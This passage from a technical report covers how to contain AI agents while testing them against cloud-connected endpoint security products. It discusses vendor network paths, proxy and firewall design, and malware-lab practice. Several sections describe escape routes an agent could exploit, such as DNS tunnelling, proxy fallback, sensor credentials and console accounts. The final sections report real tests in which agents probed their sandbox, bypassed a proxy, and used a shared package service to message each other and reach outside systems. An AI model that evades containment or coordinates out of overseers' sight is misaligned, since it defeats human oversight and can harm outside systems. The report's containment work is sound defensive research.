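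The rules that run on the central server need their own updates. Elastic releases them every two weeks and again recommends that sealed sites refresh them at least monthly, according to Elastic's *Install and update prebuilt rules in air-gapped environments*. Each set of rules fits one version of the product, so an evaluator who refreshes the rules monthly but never upgrades the product will miss any rules written for newer versions. Staff can also export rules from a connected installation and import them by hand, but the export omits some of the lists that suppress false alarms, so staff have to move those lists separately.

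Wazuh's *Configuration* describes a downloadable snapshot of known software vulnerabilities, which replaces a feed that a connected server updates every hour. Wazuh uses this data to list vulnerable programs on each machine, so an old snapshot makes that list incomplete but should have little effect on whether Wazuh detects an attack in progress.

How much a month's delay in updates affects detection depends on what the AI agent does. If the agent downloads malware that became common last week, old patterns may miss it, while current ones would probably catch it. If it writes a new program, current patterns would not contain that program either, although a newer machine-learning model might still classify it more accurately. The sensor reacts to what it detects in the same kind of way whether its patterns are old or current, because updates change only what it recognises.

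Carrying updates in by hand also lets the evaluator decide when the defence changes, so two AI agents tested a week apart can face identical patterns and rules. Prinos and Brush could not arrange this with their connected product. Elastic describes a tool that packs updates into dated bundles with a list of their contents, and the console shows which update each sensor has installed. An evaluator can check the installed update before a run and publish it with the results. Keeping the same bundle for many months would make each new model look stronger against an increasingly outdated defence, so a claim about current defences also needs a test with a fresh bundle. Each update takes staff time, and someone has to check the files before they enter the range.

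### Analysing exported logs

An evaluator can also copy records out of the range and analyse them on a connected system. Someone can carry the records out on a disk. To export them during the run, the evaluator can use a data diode, a hardware link that lets data out but not back in. Velociraptor supports the manual method with offline collectors, programs that gather records on a machine and write them to files without contacting a server. Staff can then load the files into a separate copy of Velociraptor.

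Exporting the logs preserves detection that works from records, including rules, links between events on different machines, and the judgement of human analysts. It cannot reproduce a verdict that depends on a file's contents unless the evaluator exports the file too. Analysts can apply new rules to the logs months later, but they should report the date of those rules, because a match with a rule that the vendor wrote after the attack is not evidence that a company would have noticed the attack at the time.

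The exported records also need enough detail, which a product's default settings may not provide. By default, Elastic's sensor leaves command-line arguments out of most process records, merges some rapid events and drops activity that its rules classify as noise. These defaults save storage in a company with thousands of machines. In a test they could remove the command that explains an attack, so the evaluator should change them before the run. The records also contain text that the AI agent chose, such as file names and commands. The analysis system should treat that text as untrusted, especially if another language model reads it.

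This analysis triggers no response to the AI agent, even if the records leave the range in real time. The evaluator can still compare the time of the first alert with the time the agent reached its goal to see how long a defender would have had to respond, but not whether the response would have worked. The main costs are storage and analysts' time, plus the hardware if the evaluator uses a data diode.

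### Replaying the attack against a connected product

A replay can test cloud detection without giving the AI agent a connection. The evaluator records the commands, files and timing of an attack in the sealed range, then builds a second copy of the range with the security product connected to its vendor. A script repeats the recorded actions there with no model present. File queries, cloud verdicts, detonation and automated response can work as they would for a customer, but the replay exposes the AI agent's tools to the vendor.

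No model runs in the copy, so nothing there can notice the new connection and decide to use it. But the recorded tools are still working code, and one that spreads by itself or contacts outside addresses could do so during the replay. The evaluator therefore has to examine every tool and command beforehand and still restrict the network.

A replay shows whether the product detects a fixed series of actions, but not how the AI agent would have reacted to the product. Suppose the script steals a password at step 9 and uses it at step 10, and the connected product blocks the theft. The script can then stop or continue with the password from the original recording, which a live attacker would not have had. An AI agent might have tried another account, written a different tool or given up. The replay's results after the first effective block are therefore uncertain.

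This uncertainty can be wide. Suppose an AI agent completes ten attacks in the sealed range, and the evaluator replays each one. The product blocks six of the replays, and the other four finish. Against the connected product, the agent would have completed four of the ten attacks if it could never recover from a block, and all ten if it always recovered. Its success rate on these attacks is therefore between 40% and 100%, provided the product would have treated the live agent the same way as the replays. If the product had blocked none of the replays, the result would be much clearer.

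An evaluator can narrow this range with one more sealed test. If the replay shows that the product disabled an account at step 9, the evaluator can restore the sealed network and the AI agent's history to that point, disable the same account locally, and let the agent continue. This tests how the agent adapts to a realistic block, though a connected product might have taken further action later.

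Timing can also distort a replay. A script that compresses a 15-hour attack into 20 minutes gives the vendor less time to detonate a file and send out a verdict, and the burst of activity may itself look suspicious. Keeping the original pauses is therefore safer, though the replay then takes as long as the attack. Some recorded commands will fail for unrelated reasons, such as a changed network address or an expired login, and the evaluator has to distinguish these from commands the security product blocked.

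A second replay may give different results from the first, because the vendor may have analysed the tools in the meantime and old alerts may remain. During Prinos and Brush's experiment, Microsoft's automated response also began using types of block that had not appeared in the earlier records. A replay therefore tests the product as it is that day, which may differ from the product on the day of the original attack. The evaluator has to pay for the second range and the product licence, and clear stored alerts between replays.

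### How the substitutes compare

| Substitute | What the evaluator installs | Detection that survives | How old it becomes | Reaction during the AI agent's run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted server | Sensors, database and console in the range | Local file and behaviour checks, central rules | As old as the last update | Yes, from sensors that can block, or from a human or AI defender | Set-up, tuning and sometimes a licence |
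| Private reputation service | Local server with the vendor's file verdicts | Verdicts on known files | As old as the last synchronisation | Yes, if the product blocks on these verdicts | Vendor contract and another server |
| Updates carried in by hand | File server and rule store in the range | Patterns, models and rules from the last delivery | Up to a month on Elastic's minimum schedule | Same as the sensor gives without them | Staff time at every update |
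| Exported logs | Log collectors and a disk or one-way link | Rules and human analysis applied to records | Analysts can use current rules | None | Storage and analysts' time |
| Connected replay | Second range with the connected product | Local and cloud detection of the recorded actions | Current on the day of the replay | None; the product reacts only to the script | Second range, clean-up and exposure of tools |

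## Listing what the sensor must reach

If the evaluator can't answer their question with any of these substitutes, the sensors need a live connection, and the evaluator has to decide which traffic to let through. Vendors publish lists of network addresses so that customers' firewalls don't block the product by mistake. To turn such a list into a containment plan, the evaluator also needs to know what data each address receives, what it can send back, who else uses it and what stops working without it. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product, is a good example because Microsoft documents it in detail and offers two ways to connect it.

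### One domain for five services

With streamlined connectivity, the current default, the customer's firewall permits one wildcard domain, which covers every name with the same ending. Microsoft says five services share that domain. In the older mode, standard connectivity, each service has its own addresses. The table counts the addresses Microsoft listed in July 2024 for commercial customers in the US, the EU and the UK.

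| Service | What it carries | Older addresses | Probable loss if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud protection | File metadata out, verdicts back | 2 wildcards | Cloud verdicts |
| Malware sample storage | Copies of suspicious files out | 20 | Cloud scanning and detonation of new files |
| Investigation sample storage | Files from automated investigations out | 10 | Parts of those investigations |
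| Command and control | Response commands and detection logic in | 10 | Remote response and new detection logic |
| Diagnostic data | Activity records out | 4 | Central analysis and the alerts it raises |

(The last column is inferred from each service's purpose. Microsoft marks these services as required, and its lists do not say what fails if a firewall blocks only one.)

In streamlined mode, a filter that follows Microsoft's list must permit all five services or none, so an evaluator who wants verdicts without uploads has to rely on the product's own sample-submission settings. The evaluator could record the individual names that sensors contact under the wildcard and block some of them. But such a rule might fail without warning, because the list does not match those names to services and Microsoft reserves the same domain for future services. Consolidation suits ordinary customers, since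 Microsoft says it shortened their list of addresses by more than 60%.

Filtering by IP address does not separate verdicts from uploads either. Microsoft publishes two groups of addresses. The first is dedicated to Defender and covers cloud protection, both kinds of sample storage, and command and control. In July 2024 it contained 1,024 addresses in the US, 512 in the EU, and 32 each in the UK and Australia. The second group covers diagnostic data, which Microsoft notes can include data for its other services. Allowing the second group therefore opens a path to services unrelated to the test, but blocking it probably loses the records that central analysis depends on.

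### Blocking uploads in the older mode

Standard connectivity gives the evaluator more control because a firewall could block the 30 storage addresses and permit the ones that return verdicts. The product would then probably assess new files on metadata alone, as it does when the customer turns off sample submission. The effects may differ, though, because the sensor would still try to upload samples and might hold a file while it waited. An evaluator can check this before the test by running a harmless, unfamiliar program with the storage addresses open and then blocked.

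Blocking the command and control channel would disable more. This channel delivers the remote response, which did nearly all the blocking in Prinos and Brush's lab. Microsoft explains in its list for commercial customers that the channel also delivers updates to the EDR detection logic. An evaluator who carries in antivirus updates by hand therefore does not control every change to a connected sensor.

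Evaluators may not always be able to avoid the shared domain by using the older mode. Microsoft has no plans to retire the old addresses, but customers in new regions cannot choose them. Microsoft also tells all customers to keep the new domain reachable, whichever mode they use. An evaluator who does so reopens the combined path, which a compromised machine could use even if its sensor still used the old addresses. In its list for US government customers, Microsoft describes the domain as initially required only for streamlined connectivity. Blocking it may therefore work for now, but Microsoft gives no assurance that this will continue.

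Another risk is that a wildcard covering the storage addresses would let a machine in the range send data to a stranger's account. The addresses belong to the general storage service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where any customer can rent space under the same parent domain. Microsoft tells customers to exempt only the specific Defender addresses from inspection, not the whole domain.

That wildcard can still end up on an allow-list by accident. It is listed among the addresses for Microsoft's web console, which analysts need but the range's machines do not. It is also listed in the requirements for old systems such as Windows 7, which an evaluator might include to make a network realistic. For those systems, Microsoft provides a test program that finds the specific storage addresses, which the evaluator can use instead of the wildcard.

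### What a proxy cannot check

Many company proxies can read encrypted traffic by presenting their own certificate to the program, decrypting the data, and encrypting it again for the real destination. Certificate pinning prevents this because the program refuses any certificate but the one it expects. Defender's connections use pinning, and Microsoft does not support inspecting them. A proxy can still record when a machine connected, where it connected, and how much data it sent, but not whether that data was routine metadata or a copy of the AI agent's newest tool. On Linux, Microsoft identifies two error codes that indicate a pinning refusal, which helps an evaluator find a proxy that is inspecting this traffic by mistake.

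Microsoft documents a setting that turns off pinning for the antivirus software's cloud channel. It is a workaround for machines that cannot check whether a certificate is still valid, and Microsoft calls it "not best practice". The setting does not affect other services, so the EDR traffic would stay unreadable.

Microsoft has also changed its advice on this setting. An earlier version of *Configure your devices to connect to the Defender for Endpoint service* told customers with otherwise offline machines to use a value that disabled both pinning and the checks for revoked certificates. A later version recommends a value that disables only the revocation checks. An evaluator who followed the earlier instructions would have weakened the connection more than the later ones require.

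The proxy cannot identify the sensor by a login either, because the sensor connects from a built-in system account and requiring user authentication at the proxy breaks the connection. An AI agent that controls the machine could find the proxy's address and send its own requests there, and the proxy could not distinguish them from the sensor's by login or contents. Microsoft says that a fixed proxy set only for Defender ensures that only Defender traffic crosses it, but that may hold only for ordinary programs, which do not use the setting.

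### Services the sensor depends on

The sensor also needs DNS, which translates names into numeric addresses. Microsoft says that machines always require it, even behind a proxy. If the range's DNS server forwards every query, a machine can send data outside the range by hiding it in the names it looks up.

Certificate checks are easier to overlook. Windows rather than Defender downloads the lists of revoked certificates, using a separate and usually unencrypted connection. Microsoft warns that if the firewall blocks these downloads, the cloud protection connection can fail even when tests of the individual addresses succeed. An evaluator who relied on those tests would wrongly report the product as connected when it was receiving no cloud verdicts. To check the cloud protection connection itself, Microsoft provides a test command and a harmless file that the product should block only if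 the connection works.

One of Microsoft's preferred fixes is a system-wide Windows proxy, but every Windows service that uses the default proxy setting can then connect through it. An evaluator can avoid this by hosting the certificate lists on a server inside the range, which Microsoft also supports.

Several other entries on Microsoft's lists are optional in a range:

| Service | When the evaluator can leave it out | What the range loses |
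|---|---|---|
| Antivirus and product updates | When an internal server supplies them | Nothing, if staff keep that server current |
| SmartScreen web protection (reputation checks on websites) | When machines in the range do little web browsing | Web filtering and the customer's own rules for blocking addresses |
| SmartScreen application checks | When the test does not depend on the reputation of downloaded programs | Trust checks on those programs |
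| Push notifications for remote sessions | When a slower start is acceptable | Some speed in opening a session |

Push notifications are a good candidate for removal because they do not work through a proxy and they use Microsoft's general sign-in services, which customers of its other products also use. Microsoft marks them as optional for commercial customers but required for US government customers, explaining that they support the performance of remote sessions. An evaluator should therefore use the list for the exact type of tenant (the customer's separate account in the vendor cloud).

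### Direct connections when the proxy fails

A proxy setting specifies the sensor's route, but it may not stop the sensor from using another. Microsoft's documentation is unclear on this point. Its main page about proxy settings does not mention a direct connection as a fallback. In its instructions for checking connectivity, Microsoft writes that Defender "will fall back, it fails to access the defined proxy", a garbled sentence that does not name the fallback. Microsoft is clearest in its instructions for a related product that prevents data leaks, where it says that Defender for Endpoint falls back to a direct connection if it cannot reach the proxy.

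An evaluator should assume that the fallback exists and block direct connections at the firewall. Without that block, a proxy failure could move the sensor's traffic to an unfiltered path while the console still showed the machine as healthy. The product's antivirus and EDR components have separate proxy settings, so both need to be configured. The antivirus software stores the last proxy that worked, and it does not use its fixed proxy to download updates from Microsoft.

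Microsoft's connection test helps find such a path. It tries several routes, including one with the proxy disabled, and Microsoft counts the sensor as able to communicate if any of them succeeds. In a range, however, an evaluator has to treat success with the proxy disabled as a containment fault, because it shows that the machine can reach the vendor directly.

### Commands from the vendor console

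The connection also carries commands from the vendor cloud into the range. Staff can use the web console to isolate a machine or open a live response session, a remote command line for running scripts and copying files to and from the machine. A firewall that refuses incoming connections doesn't prevent any of this, because the sensor opens the connection from inside and the commands arrive over that same connection.

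The accounts that can log in to the console are therefore part of the range's boundary. If the AI agent found a console password on an administrator's machine and could reach the console, it might command every machine in the tenant, including any outside the range. The AI attackers in Balassone and colleagues' experiments did much the same with Velociraptor, but its server was inside a sealed range. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping console passwords off the range's machines and using a tenant that contains only those machines.

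Remote commands can also spoil a measurement. If an employee isolates a machine during a run, the result reflects that person's decision as well as the product's automation. The evaluator needs to agree on who may act before the run, and afterward compare the console's record of actions with the record of the attack.

The vendor can also change the defence between two runs without the customer seeing the change. Microsoft (2026) says in a notice about Defender on Linux that it sends internal configuration updates to sensors to improve detection or reduce resource use, and in rare cases to adjust or disable features while it fixes a serious fault. It does not show customers the contents of these updates, though it says they leave customers' own policies unchanged.

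### Address lists that change

The same notice shows why an allow-list needs maintenance. Defender on Linux now receives these internal updates from new addresses. Microsoft added the addresses for US government customers to its list on 3 March 2026, sent the general notice on 12 June and repeated it on 23 September. An evaluator who relied on notices would have learned of the change more than three months after Microsoft listed the government addresses.

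Sensors that cannot reach the new address keep running, but they may miss critical configuration changes and new features. Nothing changes for the user, so an evaluator would have little reason to suspect that the defence had fallen behind. The commercial address contains the word "skype", which Microsoft describes as a leftover unrelated to Skype. Someone tidying the allow-list could easily take the address for a mistake and delete it. Microsoft shares the address's infrastructure among services, so allowing it opens the range to more than Defender.

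In 2022, Microsoft added required addresses for Linux and macOS and warned that sensors older than that February's version would soon stop receiving protection updates, according to a copy of the notice in Handsontek's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on Linux and MacOS*. Anyone running an older sensor therefore had to update it as well as the allow-list. Microsoft removed one address from its government list in August 2023 and replaced another, for product updates on Linux and macOS, in April 2026. An obsolete entry leaves open a path that the test no longer needs, though it does not weaken the defence.

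The evaluator should save a dated copy of the vendor's list with each set of results and check for changes before the next test. Microsoft's July 2024 instructions included a table matching the old addresses to their services, which the current version omits. An evaluator who kept the old table could still work out what an existing firewall rule was for.

### How WatchGuard and Elastic differ

WatchGuard, another security vendor, offers a relay for isolated machines. Its *Add a Proxy (Windows Computers)* describes a computer that forwards traffic for up to 100 machines, several times the number in the ranges Balassone and colleagues used in their experiments. Only the relay needs a connection to WatchGuard's cloud, so the firewall rule can be narrower, but the relay also becomes an obvious target for the AI agent. It cannot download software patches, and Linux machines cannot use it to install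 or update the security software. If an administrator selects no proxy, the sensors try to connect directly.

Elastic's self-hosted product can run without contacting any outside destination once staff carry in the updates and switch off the cloud lookups. Commands from its console to the sensors can also stay inside the range. But an evaluator who chooses Elastic for this reason gives up the vendor's live cloud analysis and may be measuring a different kind of defence.

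## Building a filtered path to the vendor

Antivirus testers ran into this conflict when security products began to consult their vendors' online databases. In May 2009, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members come from the security and testing industries, adopted guidance on the problem. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) explains that testers had traditionally worked in sealed laboratories, where they controlled everything and anyone with the same materials could repeat a test. To test a product that relied on outside services fairly, they had to let it connect to those services and give up some of that control.

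AMTSO's guidance recommends a filter between the laboratory and the internet. The tester lets each product reach the web addresses, domains, ports and protocols it needs, and the filter blocks, redirects or slows all other traffic. At a minimum, the filter keeps the malware from sending spam, flooding other computers or spreading as a worm. AMTSO also tells testers to log the permitted traffic and, where they know enough about the protocol, decrypt it, because a product may send out confidential details of the tester's sample collection. It encourages vendors to explain what their products transmit.

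AMTSO warns that tests of connected products are no longer exactly reproducible, because nobody can freeze a remote service. When a product is tested later, its vendor has had more time to learn about a threat. AMTSO suggests running tests at the same time, or running a great many over a long period and comparing the results statistically. The second method is expensive for AI agents. At the median cost and duration of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000 and take about nine weeks if run one after another. Running two AI agents side by side is cheaper, but if the vendor shares verdicts between customers, its verdict on one attack could still affect how its product responds to the other.

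### Lessons from containing live malware

The guidance leaves the details of the filter to the tester. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) provides many of them, drawn from six years of running a system for studying live malware. Much of that malware received its commands over the internet, so it would do little in a sealed laboratory, but with open access it could attack other people's computers.

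The team first blocked all outside traffic and redirected it to a server that accepted everything but sent no meaningful reply. From what the malware tried to send, they worked out which traffic fetched its commands, allowed only that traffic, and ran the malware again. They kept each permission as narrow as they could. For example, they might allow only web requests with a similar address structure, because the malware could use other web requests to attack websites.

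In GQ, a gateway separates the internet, the infected machines and a management network that the researchers use to control the virtual machines. A separate server decides how to handle each connection, and the gateway usually carries out the decision. In the original version the gateway did both, and the team had to take the system down to change a rule. Each infected machine has its own virtual network number, so the gateway can always identify which machine sent the traffic. A final filter limits the rate of connections, even if the other rules would allow more.

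Even careful rules did not anticipate everything the malware would do. While studying the Storm botnet in 2008, the team thought it understood the machines that relayed orders, which published articles described as harmless in themselves. Then the team's dummy server received unexpected file-transfer attempts. Someone controlling the botnet was trying to use the machines to plant malicious code on websites, and a looser policy would have let the attempts through. A year later, the team permitted one test email from another family of malware to a Google server. Google recognised the malware's greeting, and the laboratory's machines soon appeared on a public blacklist.

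Other researchers published little about their precautions. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich et al., 2012) reviewed 36 papers that relied on running malware. Containment was relevant to 28 of them, and 71% of those did not discuss it. In their own experiments, Rossow and colleagues redirected spam and infection attempts to decoy machines, capped connections and bandwidth, and placed an intrusion detector in the path. As a deliberate compromise between realism and containment, they let web, chat and name-lookup traffic out so that the malware could still receive orders.

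### When the contained program can look for a way out

These methods work best when the contained program's traffic is predictable or easy to distinguish from the product's. Ordinary malware contacts the addresses its author chose. An AI agent can read a machine's settings, infer that a path to the vendor exists, and try to use it. It may also act differently in every run, which makes earlier traffic less useful for predicting what it will do next. The Storm incident is the closest parallel to an AI agent, because a person was directing the machines and found a new use for them.

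AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. AISI placed it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent's commands, and blocked outside access except through internal proxies to language models. AISI then told the agent to learn all it could about its surroundings. The agent used names in network settings and certificates to identify AISI and infer an employee's full name. AISI added another proxy layer to hide the names, but the agent bypassed it and connected directly to outside services.

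The added proxy failed because the network still allowed another route, which only a firewall could have closed. The experiment shows what an AI agent can find when asked to look, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would look unprompted. However, an agent told to attack a network has good reason to explore, and could come across the path to the vendor while doing its assigned work.

The network is only part of the containment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation by which tools the model can use, how well the computer hosting the sandbox is protected, and which connections the sandbox can make. Kreibich and colleagues assumed malware could not break out of its virtual machine. That assumption is riskier for an AI agent that is good at finding software flaws, and AISI recommends strong virtual-machine isolation for high-risk tests. The network design below depends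 on that isolation, because an agent that takes over the host computer may be able to bypass every filter.

### A reference network

The design combines practices from malware research and AI evaluation. The combination is untested, so an evaluator should treat it as a starting point. The table lists the connections each part of the design may open.

| Part | May open connections to | Must not reach |
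|---|---|---|
| AI agent's starting machine | Target machines | Sensor network, proxy, internet |
| Target machines with sensors | Other targets where the scenario allows it; the proxy | The internet directly; other targets over the sensor network |
| Proxy | Listed vendor addresses, through the outer firewall | The evaluator's internal systems |
| Log store | Nothing | Everything |
| Evaluator's control network | Proxy, firewalls, log store and virtual-machine hosts | The internet, except for the evaluator's own supervised access |

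**Default deny.** The evaluator first blocks every connection out of the range. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, requires this for its cyber evaluations. According to its *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a METR sandbox can initially reach only a local name server and the other machines in the same test. The evaluator can then apply Kreibich and colleagues' method to the sensor. With no AI agent running, the evaluator records which connections the sensor attempts, compares them with the vendor's list, and opens only those the test needs. The agent's starting machine gets no path to the vendor, so the agent must take over a monitored machine before it can try to reach the vendor.

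Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers. METR's *Isolation Levels* points out that a sandbox's network rules do not apply to these tools. An evaluator should switch them off, because they could give the AI agent internet access that bypasses the range's firewall.

Each monitored machine gets a second network connection for its sensor, which leads only to the proxy. This keeps the sensors' traffic apart from the attack traffic in the logs and makes unexpected destinations easier to notice. The sensor network has to block traffic between machines, or the AI agent could use it to move between parts of the range that the scenario keeps apart. Giving each machine its own virtual network, as in GQ, blocks that traffic and also identifies the sender. The evaluator's control network is also separate, and no machine in the range connects to it.

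**A proxy outside the range.** The proxy holds the allow-list, so the AI agent must not be able to administer it. It should run on a machine outside the range's Active Directory and accept administrator connections only from the control network. METR runs its proxies outside the sandbox and has them refuse connections to private addresses, so a sandbox cannot use them to reach internal systems. The proxy's certificates and error messages should also reveal little. When METR's system rejects a request for a provider's web search, the error message does not name the setting that would permit it, because the model under test may read the message.

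**Controlled name resolution.** The range's name server should resolve names within the range and forward no lookups to the internet. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends turning off name resolution in malware laboratories unless a simulation needs it. However, a connected sensor may need a response to its lookup before it will contact the proxy. On some of its networks, METR returns placeholder addresses, and the proxy makes the real connection if the name is on the allow-list. This setup could also prevent an AI agent from smuggling data out in name lookups, but the evaluator would have to check that the sensor accepts placeholders.

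No password or key from the range should work outside it. METR's sandboxes, for instance, hold no key for the model, because a trusted program outside makes all the calls to it. The sensor's credentials are an unavoidable exception. Any update server should be read-only from the range, and the log store should accept new records but not let range machines read or change old ones. Even a legitimate service can reveal too much. In AISI's experiment, one request returned more than a thousand model names, from which OpenClaw reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

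**A second, independent firewall** stands between the proxy and the internet and permits only the vendor's published addresses. It should use different software and administrator accounts from the proxy, so that one flaw or stolen password does not open both. If, for example, each filter had a 1% chance of a serious mistake in any run, both would fail together in one run in 10,000 if the mistakes were independent, but in about one in 100 if both copied the same faulty list. Checking domain names at the proxy and IP addresses at the firewall makes a shared mistake less likely, though the evaluator must maintain two lists.

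The range's sensors should report to a dedicated tenant with no other machines in it. AWS similarly recommends placing each malware laboratory in its own account, under organisation-wide rules that limit what the account's users can change. The separation matters most when the evaluator's offices use the same security vendor, because the range then has a path to the service that protects the evaluator. As a comparable precaution, METR's system does not allow the services that receive its own monitoring data to be added to a list of named hosts.

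**Limits on volume and time.** The evaluator can measure the sensors' normal traffic during a scripted attack and cap traffic somewhat above that level. METR shuts down one type of virtual machine after it has moved about 8 GiB of data. A cap limits bulk theft and floods of traffic, but a list of stolen passwords may take only a few kilobytes, and one email was enough to expose Kreibich and colleagues' laboratory. The path should open only for the run. When the run ends, the evaluator can stop the AI agent, give the sensors a few minutes to send their last records, and then close the path.

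The path should have a **stop switch that fails closed**, meaning that a fault shuts the path instead of leaving it open. For example, the outer firewall could permit traffic only while a monitoring program on the control network renews its permission every minute. If that program crashes or detects a forbidden destination, the permission expires. Similarly, METR's strict setting prevents a test from starting if one of its controls is missing. The switch should also pause the AI agent. Otherwise the agent would continue against a product that had lost its cloud connection, and the result would mix testing with and without the cloud.

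Following AMTSO's advice on logging, the evaluator should record traffic at both the proxy and the outer firewall. A connection that appears only in the firewall's log bypassed the proxy. GQ also recorded at two points, inside the system and at its outer edge. Because of certificate pinning, the evaluator's logs will usually not show the contents that AMTSO wanted testers to inspect.

AMTSO notes that internet providers may also filter or slow a test laboratory's unusual traffic, and it advises testers to agree terms with them beforehand. A range on rented servers needs the host's permission as well. AWS, for example, requires formal approval for malware testing and does not allow malicious traffic to leave the laboratory's network.

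### An AI agent in the sensor's position

The main weakness of this design is that an AI agent with administrator rights on a monitored machine can use the sensor's network connection and proxy settings, and perhaps its stored credentials. The vendor's tamper protection makes some of this harder, but the proxy still cannot reliably distinguish the sensor's connections from the agent's.

Malware researchers try to avoid this problem by placing their monitoring out of the malware's reach. Rossow and colleagues recommend monitoring with higher privileges than the malware has, ideally from the software that runs the virtual machine. By their count, 75% of the papers they reviewed did so. An EDR sensor usually can't do this, because it is made for ordinary computers and runs inside the operating system it protects, and moving it out of the operating system would change the product under test.

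Kreibich and colleagues assumed that malware could corrupt everything on an infected machine and send any traffic, so they kept their controls outside the machine. They believed they could run malware safely as long as they could tell its attacks from the traffic carrying its orders. On a range with a connected sensor, the AI agent's traffic may be that hard to separate from the sensor's as soon as the agent controls a monitored machine, so the method that kept GQ safe is weakest once the agent has begun to succeed.

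An evaluator should assume that the AI agent can reach every permitted destination, and ask what it could do there. The agent could do little with a service that accepts only the vendor's message format and returns only verdicts, but much more with one that stores files for other customers or runs programs with internet access. METR warns, for example, that the networks for one of its sandbox types do not stop a sandbox from uploading data to a permitted software package index. The next section examines cases in which a permitted service failed, including a package proxy at OpenAI.

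The evaluator can sometimes detect misuse of the path. Monitoring from outside the virtual machine may reveal which program opened a connection, though not if the AI agent has taken control of the sensor's own process. The evaluator can also check the vendor's records, which AMTSO suggests testers request. Suppose the proxy counts 60 MB from one machine, while the vendor records 45 MB from its sensor. Repeated transmissions could explain part of the difference, but the evaluator would have reason to investigate. Both checks may come too late to stop a small transfer.

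The evaluator can also close a machine's vendor path as soon as the AI agent gains administrator rights on it. The other machines stay connected, and the agent loses the path just when it could begin to misuse it. But the sensor on that machine also loses cloud verdicts and remote commands, so the test can no longer show whether the vendor would have isolated the machine a minute later. This may be acceptable if the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the product detects the initial break-in, but it defeats the purpose of a test of automated response.

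To close the path in time, a person or program has to notice the takeover. In AISI's toolkit, the software that sends the AI agent's commands sits outside the sandbox, so the evaluator can read each command before it runs. METR recommends that a person review commands live during high-risk tests because "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." Live review of a 15-hour run takes several shifts of skilled staff, and it misses whatever a program does after the agent has started it on a target machine and moved on.

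### What each kind of filter permits

A filter can identify permitted traffic by IP address, destination name, or sender. Each method stops some traffic that the others let through, but an AI agent with administrator rights on a monitored machine may be able to send traffic that passes all three.

Filtering by address is simple and requires no decryption. It blocks connections outside the vendor's published ranges but permits every service at an allowed address, including services for other customers if the vendor uses shared infrastructure. METR limits each allowed range to 256 addresses and one port, but its proxy passes that traffic through without reading it. If a vendor spreads its service over many addresses, the rules can become long and quickly go out of date.

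Filtering by hostname can separate services that share an address, and it still works when the address behind a name changes. The proxy should look up the name itself, because a compromised machine could otherwise pair an approved name with any address. Even then, a proxy that cannot decrypt a connection can read only the name the machine presented, so it cannot confirm that the request inside is for the same service. METR's strict setting does not allow wildcards in its list of permitted hosts, so it would not accept Microsoft's combined domain for Defender.

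METR's proxy also restricts what a sandbox can send to a named host. By default it permits requests that fetch data and almost none that upload it. An exception lets the sandbox copy code from three hosting sites but not publish to them. As METR notes, a fetch request can still carry data out in its address or headers. The restriction would also be a poor fit for a sensor, which has to send metadata and activity records to work. Finally, a proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic to enforce such rules on it, and pinning prevents that.

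Filtering by sensor identity means accepting traffic only from a sender that can prove it is the sensor, for example with a certificate. This blocks machines without a sensor and perhaps other programs on a monitored machine, but not an AI agent that has obtained the certificate or can make the sensor's process send data. Storing the certificate's private key in a security chip may prevent the agent from copying it to another machine, but the agent might still use it on that machine. The method also needs the vendor's support.

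An evaluator can build these filters with a firewall allow-list, a proxy or a vendor-specific relay, which is a server that the vendor supplies and its sensors trust. In principle, a relay could decrypt the sensors' messages, reject uploads and forward only permitted message types. Whether it does depends on the vendor, and many relays may forward everything.

| | Plain allow-list | Proxy | Vendor-specific relay |
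|---|---|---|---|
| Usual basis for a decision | Numeric address and port | Hostname, port and sending machine | Sensor identity and, if the vendor supports it, message type |
| What the evaluator can log | Machine, address, time and volume | The same, plus the hostname | Potentially the contents of messages |
| What a compromised machine can still do | Contact any service at a permitted address | Send data to any permitted hostname | Send messages that the relay accepts as the sensor's |
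| Likely cause of failure | Shared or outdated addresses | A second route around it, or a broad wildcard | A flaw in the relay, or a relay that checks too little |
| Upkeep | Tracking address changes | Tracking names and securing a server | Relying on the vendor for updates and documentation |

A relay offers the most control if it actually checks messages, but it has to interpret data from machines that an AI agent may control, and a flaw in its software could give the agent a foothold outside the range. A proxy that never decrypts the traffic interprets less, so it has fewer places for such a flaw. For a product like Defender, which uses pinned connections and whose sensor doesn't log in to the proxy, the practical choice is a proxy that checks names, followed by a firewall that checks addresses. Together they restrict a compromised machine to the vendor's services, but they don't control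 what it sends to them.

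## How permitted network paths have failed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had acted against outside systems during security tests. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but permitted an internal service for installing software, and the AI agents got out through it. AISI had left the internet open on purpose. Anthropic's test networks were connected to the internet, though Anthropic had believed they were offline. None of these paths was a sensor's connection to its vendor's cloud, and only OpenAI's resembles selective egress. All three cases are still evidence of what AI agents may do when they can reach outside systems, and of how long it can take anyone to notice.

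### A package service with its own way out

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes tests that ran in containers, isolated software environments that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. The AI agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, in its research network. Artifactory fetched packages from public sources and passed them to the containers, which didn't have to contact those sources themselves.

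The package service therefore had a connection that the containers lacked. Many tests also shared the service and used the same login. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later went to OpenAI's offices to examine the AI agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that, as they understand it, Artifactory was not designed to keep users' activity separate. An agent in one container could see what agents in other containers had fetched.

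The AI agents first misused Artifactory to exchange messages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The shared login let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

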